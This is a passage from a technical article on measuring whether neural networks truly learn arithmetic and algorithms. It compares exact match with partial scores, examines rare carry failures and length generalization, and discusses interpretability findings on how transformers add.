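Node accuracy barely changes while graph accuracy falls to zero. Node accuracy also hides differences between training runs. At 160 nodes, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.3 points for node accuracy and 21.5 points for graph accuracy.

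The formula qⁿ is a reasonable guide here, but it can be far off for another algorithm. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) reports node accuracy and graph accuracy for the same type of network on 800-node graphs. Breadth-first search had 98.7% node accuracy and 0.2% graph accuracy. Finding a maximal independent set (a set of unconnected nodes to which no more can be added) had a similar node accuracy of 98.8%, but its graph accuracy was 18.0%. The errors in the second task must have been concentrated in fewer graphs.

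The paper's own model scored 100% on both node and graph accuracy at every size. Three competing methods had only node scores available. One of these had 99.00% node accuracy on breadth-first search with 64 nodes, so its graph accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 99%. Another had 99.96%, which puts its graph accuracy above 97%. A node score alone gives a good estimate of graph accuracy only when it is this close to 100%.

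### Copying numbers into code

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026), Haque, Gupta and colleagues tested copying without arithmetic. They had 11 open language models write Python code containing a list of long decimal numbers, with 200 runs per model at each list length. An output was valid only if every number appeared in it exactly. They also recorded the match rate, the share of numbers that appeared.

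For lists of 100 numbers, the last column below divides the average number of missing numbers by the share of invalid runs.

| Model | Mean match rate | Valid runs | Valid runs predicted by q¹⁰⁰ | Numbers missing per invalid run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 66.5% | 72% | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 94.5% | 73% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 94.5% | 7% | 48 |

The two Llama models have nearly the same match rate, but the larger one produced invalid code six times as often. DeepSeek-R1 has a much lower match rate than the smaller Llama model but the same share of valid runs. Choosing between these models requires the share of valid runs, and fixing them also requires the last column, since one missing number and 48 missing numbers probably have different causes.

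No model produced a valid output for 300 or 500 numbers. The averages also became harder to interpret. On 300 numbers, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, had a mean match rate of 53%, but its median was 71% and a quarter of its runs contained none of the numbers. Reporting the median and the share of runs that scored zero would show that many runs matched most of the numbers while others matched none.

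### Where exact match goes wrong

The transcription test counts a number as missing if the model rewrites it in scientific notation. It can also be too lenient, because it searches for each number anywhere in the output. For example, it counts 12.5 as present if the model writes 112.53. Haque and colleagues did not analyse the raw outputs, so they could not tell whether the models ran out of space, refused or changed the format.

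Scoring also depends on how leading zeros are treated. In the arithmetic tests of So and colleagues, the correct answer has no leading zeros and blanks fill the remaining places, so 144 is correct and 00000144 is wrong. The invented addition task uses the opposite rule. Either rule is fine if the researcher chooses it before training and applies it to every model.

Free-form replies also require a program to extract the answer. If a model writes "41,779,965, or about 4.2 × 10⁷", a program that takes the last number gets 7. The wording of the question can also lower the score, as it did for Lee and colleagues' problems in ordinary English. Counting unreadable outputs separately helps. Gokul and Meher found only 11 unreadable outputs among their baseline's 970 wrong answers on problems with more folds than in training, which rules out formatting as the main cause.

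When a task has several correct answers, comparing with a single reference marks the others wrong. Partial scores can also accept wrong answers. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) gives an example in which [0, 1] and [1, 0] are both correct, but a node-by-node score can give full marks to [1, 1], which is wrong. A program that checks whether the whole answer is valid avoids both errors.

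Exact match also gives almost no information when it is near zero. Suppose a model improves from guessing seven digits of each answer to guessing only three. Its expected score on 1,000 problems rises from 0.0001 correct answers to 1, while its answer loss falls from 16.1 to 6.9 nats. At this stage, the loss and the accuracy at each position better indicate whether training is working.

Validation loss can also be better than accuracy for comparing small experiments. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it as the main measure for language models with 150 million parameters, because a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of average benchmark accuracy. Every variant with altered training data had higher average accuracy than the baseline, but the models ranked differently by loss than by accuracy.

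The loss has to be measured on relevant data, however. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on training a large language model, the agreement score between rankings by loss on held-out training documents and rankings by benchmark results was only 42%. With loss on selected benchmark data, it was 93%. Some of the validation data had been chosen for its agreement with benchmarks, so the higher figure may overstate the agreement. For an arithmetic model, the relevant data are the answer digits of problems like those it will solve in use. Once the model solves more than a few percent of these problems, exact match can distinguish checkpoints such as A and B, and the choice should no longer depend on partial credit.

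## When does exact match show that a model has learned the algorithm?

"This model has learned addition" can mean that it gets nearly all random sums right, that it gets every sum right up to some length, or that it carries out a procedure that works at any length. Exact match on random sums tests only the first claim. The other two need further evidence, such as tests on rare or longer problems and experiments on the network's internals.

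### Carries that random tests miss

When the two digits in a column add up to 9, a carry from the right passes to the next column. In 5555 + 4448 = 10003, a carry from the units column crosses three columns. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. The chance that a carry starts in the units column and crosses the next six columns is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁶, or 4.5 in ten million.

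| Columns crossed above the units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a random sum | 4.5% | 0.45% | 0.0045% | 0.000045% |
| Random sums needed for a 95% chance of including one | 66 | 665 | 67,000 | 6.7 million |

A model that gets every sum in the last column wrong and all other sums right will almost certainly score 100% on 1,000 random problems. The failure will also barely raise the loss. Even if the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ on each of these sums, they add just 0.00001 nats to the mean answer loss.

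Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found a less extreme failure of this kind by working out how a small model added. The model had one layer and three attention heads, and it wrote the highest digit first. Its loss on five-digit sums fell to 0.009 nats per digit. They looked at which digits each head attended to, disabled the heads one at a time, and concluded that the model used three columns to compute each middle digit of the answer. It added the two digits in that digit's own column, checked whether the column to the right produced a carry or added up to 9, and checked whether the next column to the right produced a carry.

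This rule is enough for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry crosses one column. In 445 + 555 = 1000 it crosses two, so the leading 1 depends on digits three columns to the right. Quirke and Barez predicted that the model would fail on such sums, and the loss on them was high. If the model used the rule for every digit, it would get 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. That is close to the 99% accuracy that *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports for the one-layer model. The paper also reports that the model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The three-column rule explains the wrong first digit but not the wrong 9, so it doesn't describe the model completely.

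Training the one-layer model on more long carries made it learn faster but didn't lower its final loss. Extra attention heads didn't help either, but a second layer did. Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They made difficult cases more common in 60% of the training data, for example by changing digits so that more columns added up to 9. In subtraction, an early model answered −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were equal, which happens once in a million random six-digit problems.

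Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes on a million test questions. If those questions were random, a carry from the units across the next six columns would appear less than once on average, so even this test provides little evidence about long carries. Individual examples provide more. Quirke and colleagues report that their models can solve 5555555555 + 4444444448 = 10000000003, where the carry crosses nine columns.

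Training stopped when the loss was very low, for example 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token. By the ln 2 argument, a true average that low would mean at most about two wrong answers in ten million on the five-digit training mixture. But each training step measures the loss on only 64 problems, so a low loss at one step doesn't rule out failures on rare problems.

### Numbers longer than those in training

A model that has fitted rules to the training problems may still fail on longer numbers, often because it can't find the digits that belong together. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave their models this information through position numbers. Transformers usually receive a number for each token's position in the sequence, but with position coupling, digits of the same place value share a number. In 653 + 049 = 0702, for example, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 might all get the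 number 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 the number 7.

Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models on sums of up to 30 digits, with the answer written lowest digit first. The median exact match over eight runs stayed above 95% up to 200 digits, the longest sums the models' position numbers allowed. For models trained on up to 10 digits, it stayed above 95% up to 70 digits, and for those trained on up to 20 digits, it did so up to 135 digits.

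These results are strong evidence that the models learned something more general than the training problems. However, the researchers chose the checkpoint for each run by its validation loss on 200-digit sums. Someone with only 30-digit problems might have chosen a worse checkpoint. The position numbers also help the models with one step of the algorithm, lining up the columns.

Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its internal vectors. The attention patterns in a trained model closely resembled those in their construction. This makes it more likely that the model learned a general procedure, but attention patterns show only where information comes from, not what the rest of the network does with it. Six-layer models did slightly worse than shallower ones, and the researchers suspect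 that deeper models are more likely to learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found that success on sums longer than those in training can depend heavily on the random seed. They labelled the digits with letters, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became `a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1`, and trained on sums of up to 40 digits. Ten runs with different starting weights all reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On 100-digit sums, the best run scored above 98%, but some scored close to zero.

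A researcher could not have used the loss or exact match at familiar lengths to decide which run to trust on longer numbers. Results also changed with the order of the training data, and accuracy on long sums fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Part of the contrast with Cho and colleagues comes from comparing a median over runs with a best run. But a median above 95% means that at least half of the coupled models scored above 95%, which is a more reliable result than one good run in ten.

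Results still depend on the random seed. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do related tasks with up to 32 digits. Accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits varied considerably across five runs with the same data but different starting weights, and accuracy beyond 32 digits stayed low. In 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues found a similar split between runs when they trained each model size 200 times. The most reliable recent result comes from Wei's 2026 grid network, which repeats one learned step as often as the problem requires.

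Longer random sums don't necessarily have long carries. Even with 200 digits, only about one random sum in 11,000 has a carry that crosses six columns in a row. This matters less if the model writes the lowest digit first, because a long chain is then no harder than a short one. The model can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. For example, if the digits in that column add up to 9, the model will have written a 0 if a carry came in and passes on, or a 9 if there is no carry.

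A model that writes the highest digit first has to work through the whole chain of carries before it writes that digit. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When the model wrote the lowest digit first, errors were about equally common with and without carries. When it wrote the highest digit first, the accuracy of even their best method declined beyond 60 digits, which they attribute to carries.

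### What wrong answers reveal

A wrong answer can show which rule a model learned in place of the intended one. Charton (2024), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. With numbers up to a million in ordinary decimal notation, a model got 84.7% of random pairs right. Here are some of its usual answers:

| Correct greatest common divisor | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
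|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

One rule accounts for nearly all of the model's answers, right and wrong. The model has a list of divisors it can recognize, made by multiplying 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 by 1, 5 or 25. It answers with the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. The last few decimal digits of a number are enough to tell whether any divisor on the list divides it, so the model has learned to use those digits rather than a general method for finding common divisors.

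The score is high because small divisors are common. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, so a model that always answers 1 gets 61%. Charton also used a test set in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. On that set, the high-scoring model correctly predicted only 13 of the 100 values. Training on more small numbers raised this to 48, and accuracy on random pairs to 97.6%.

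The Collatz task in *Transformers know more than they can tell* also allows this kind of analysis. Starting from an odd number n, the model has to apply (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halve until it is odd again. For 13 this gives 20, then 10, then 5, which is one step up and two halvings. Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57.

The chance that a random odd number needs a steps up and b halvings is 1/2^(a+b). The base-11 model learned the cases with one or two steps up and a single halving, which make up 1/4 + 1/8, or 37.5%, of all inputs, and its measured accuracy was 37.3%. When an input with one or two steps up needed more than one halving, the model halved only once, so its answer was too large by a power of two. By this pattern, it would answer 10 for 13.

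In base 27, 71.4% of answers were correct and another 21.6% were off by a factor that was exactly a power of two, so the model's usual mistake was to stop halving too early.

The base-24 model scored 99.7%, one of the best results, but it failed on every input with 11 or more steps up. About one odd number in a thousand has that many. A model can therefore score 99.7% on a large random test and still fail on a whole class of inputs.

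In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) used errors to find out why small models trained on two-digit sums fail on three-digit ones. The two-digit sums cover all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so the models had seen every column rule they needed.

This also makes a random split of the two-digit sums a poor test. A simple lookup of the combinations seen in training got 100% of the randomly held-out sums right. When the split kept sustained carries out of the training data, the lookup got none of the test sums right.

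The trained model failed in several ways, and fixing one revealed the next:

- **Layout.** The model got 92% of two-digit sums right but only 0.08% of the same sums with an extra zero in front, such as 049 + 007. Adding this format to the training data raised the score to 44%, though accuracy in the original format fell to 59%.
- **Carry.** In two-digit sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and equals the carry. The model went on treating it as a carry in three-digit sums such as 201 + 760 = 0961, where it should be 9. Examples aimed at this mistake reversed the preference, while the same amount of repeated old data didn't.
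- **Recombination.** The model now often got the upper two digits right but attached the wrong lower ones. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones gave 58.5% exact match on sums that carry into the thousands, compared with 39.0% for a control with the same amount of extra data.
- **Tens digit.** In a larger model, nearly all the remaining errors with correct upper digits were in the tens place. Examples aimed at these errors raised exact match on the sums that carry into the thousands, the hardest set, from 66.4% to 82.2% over ten seeds.

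The controls are good evidence that these are separate problems, because more data of the wrong kind didn't fix them. The order is less certain, since it partly reflects the order in which Shintani applied the repairs. The 82.2% also doesn't measure how well two-digit training carries over to longer sums, because each repair added new training examples.

No score on familiar problems could have shown whether the model had learned to write the carry or to add the hundreds. In the sentence tasks of Murty and colleagues, scores on familiar problems also could not show which rule a model had learned.

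### Rules inside the network

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four pretrained language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic internally. The problems, such as 226 − 68, used numbers up to 1,000, each a single token. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. Individual neurons in the later layers then raised the scores of answers that fit some pattern. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.

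The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the disabled type fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Disabling neurons from several types that applied to a problem did much more damage than disabling the same number from types that didn't apply. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

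Many heuristics combined can still give exact answers over a limited range. If one rule narrows the result to between 150 and 180 and another requires it to end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are left, and a third rule could pick out the right one. With enough overlapping rules, a model could get every sum up to 1,000 right. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a 20-digit number, so the model would be correct up to a limit without having learned a procedure that works at any length.

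The finding may not apply to models that read one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's methods depend on separating the digits, but the models they studied use tokens that don't separate them. The researchers also chose the types of heuristic themselves, and different types might have suggested a different mechanism.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found something much closer to column addition in small models. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each place, and the second determines where a carry is needed and adds it. The paper also reports suggestive evidence of the same division of work in three language models with 7 billion parameters. Whether transformers learn the algorithm or a set of heuristics seems to depend on the model and the task.

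The accurate models of Quirke and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of a learned algorithm. The algorithm gives each column one of three states: 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. The carry out of a column is that column's state or, if the state is U, the state of the next column to the right, and so on. In 555 + 446 the states are U, U and 1, so the carry out of the hundreds column is 1. This procedure works from left to right and is correct for numbers of any length.

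To test whether the models use it, the researchers copied internal activations between problems, much as Satariyan and colleagues did for multiplication. A digit of the answer changed when the copied activation changed the carry that decides it, but not when the copy left that carry the same. In a five-digit model, the researchers then replaced all but the 48 parts they had identified, out of 152, with average values, and the model kept 94% of its original accuracy. With a random set of 48 parts left in place instead, it kept none.

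Such interventions can show that a network uses a piece of information on the problems tested. Showing that the researchers have found everything that matters is harder. If several attention heads carry the same information, disabling any one of them has little effect, and the method can miss them all. This happened with subtraction in a six-digit model, where the identified parts preserved only about half the accuracy or less. Restoring about ten missed parts brought accuracy back to at least 94%.

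Even a good explanation of a network usually describes its average behavior. The parts that Nikankin and colleagues identified in Llama 3 8B account for 96% of its performance by their measure, which is based on the scores the model gives to correct answers. The unexplained 4% could easily include a failure that occurs once in two million sums. Quirke and colleagues did their detailed tests on only four models, each for numbers of one fixed length. The procedure they describe works at any length in principle, but these tests don't show that the networks do.

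An explanation of how a model works helps find rare failures mainly by suggesting problems to test. Quirke and Barez knew to try 445 + 555 because they had seen how few columns the model used.

### Correct on average or correct on every input

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that low average error is the wrong goal for tasks with exact answers. Let ℓ(x) be 0 if a model answers problem x correctly and 1 if it doesn't. Ordinary training and testing aim for a low value of

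average error = the mean of ℓ(x) over problems drawn from some distribution.

Exact learning, an idea from the 1980s, aims for a low value of

worst-case error = the largest ℓ(x) over all valid problems.

A single wrong answer makes the worst-case error 1, however rare the problem is.

György and colleagues give an example that compares two m-bit numbers. One rule answers yes if the first number is greater than the second, and the other also answers yes if they are equal. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ for random numbers. For 20-bit numbers, a model with the wrong rule would therefore have an average error of only about one in a million. They prove that with fewer than 2^(m−1) random examples, about 524,000 for 20-bit numbers, any learning method will fail to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time.

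Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the number needed. For instance, 82 examples are enough for a maximum-margin linear classifier to learn the rule for 20-bit numbers exactly. The right examples depend on the learner, so the same 82 might not work for a neural network. Quirke and colleagues did something similar when they added more long carries to the training data.

The choice of loss can also keep a model from solving a task exactly. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Van den Broeck, who considered a transformer with weights set to solve a logic problem exactly. Further training on examples of the problem with next-token prediction could make it inexact. Cross-entropy rewards confidence in the correct token, so it can move the weights away from a solution that was already right on every input.

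György and colleagues discuss the objection that ordinary methods keep improving and may remove the mistakes that matter in practice. The objection is stronger now than when they wrote in June 2025, because the leading models in Mohsenvand's October 2026 tests failed only on sums of 300 digits or more. But by the 3/N rule, even a perfect score on those 220 problems would be compatible with a failure rate above 1%. György and colleagues reply that as people give AI systems more power to act, even unlikely mistakes can become unacceptable.

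Exactness is also hard to verify. Checking a network on every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, tests. If an ordinary program instead calls the network for one decimal column at a time and passes on the carry, there are only 200 possible inputs, and checking them all proves that the system adds numbers of any length correctly. This shortcut doesn't work for a transformer that reads the whole sum at once, because its output for one column could depend on any other digit.

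### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

People also make mistakes in arithmetic, even when they know the algorithm. Someone who gets one long sum in fifty wrong, but can explain the method and find the mistake on checking, has learned to add. By the same standard, one wrong answer shouldn't count as proof that a model hasn't learned the algorithm.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who treats every error as proof that the model hasn't learned the algorithm. It doesn't answer György and colleagues, who are concerned with whether the system gives correct answers. A user who needs the right number isn't helped by a model that has learned the procedure but makes a mistake in carrying it out. Exact match combines in one score whether the model has learned a procedure and whether it executes that procedure reliably.

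The pattern of errors helps to distinguish a model that has learned the whole procedure but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it from one that has learned only part of it, even though both could have the same exact match on a random test. If a model has learned the whole procedure, its errors should be scattered over many kinds of problem. Zhou and colleagues found this in most of their runs on 100-digit sums. More than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly over the positions. The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez and the base-24 Collatz model failed on particular classes of problem, which suggests that they had not learned part of the procedure.

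Unlike a person who slips, a model under greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer every time it sees the same input, so asking again won't show whether the error was a slip. A researcher can instead change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two numbers or the starting letter of Zhou and colleagues' labels. If the error disappears in most versions, the model has probably learned the rule but applied it incorrectly to the original input.

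Voting can reduce errors that occur independently. If each of three versions of a sum independently has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, at least two will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting won't help a model that never learned to pass a carry across six columns, because the model will get every version wrong.
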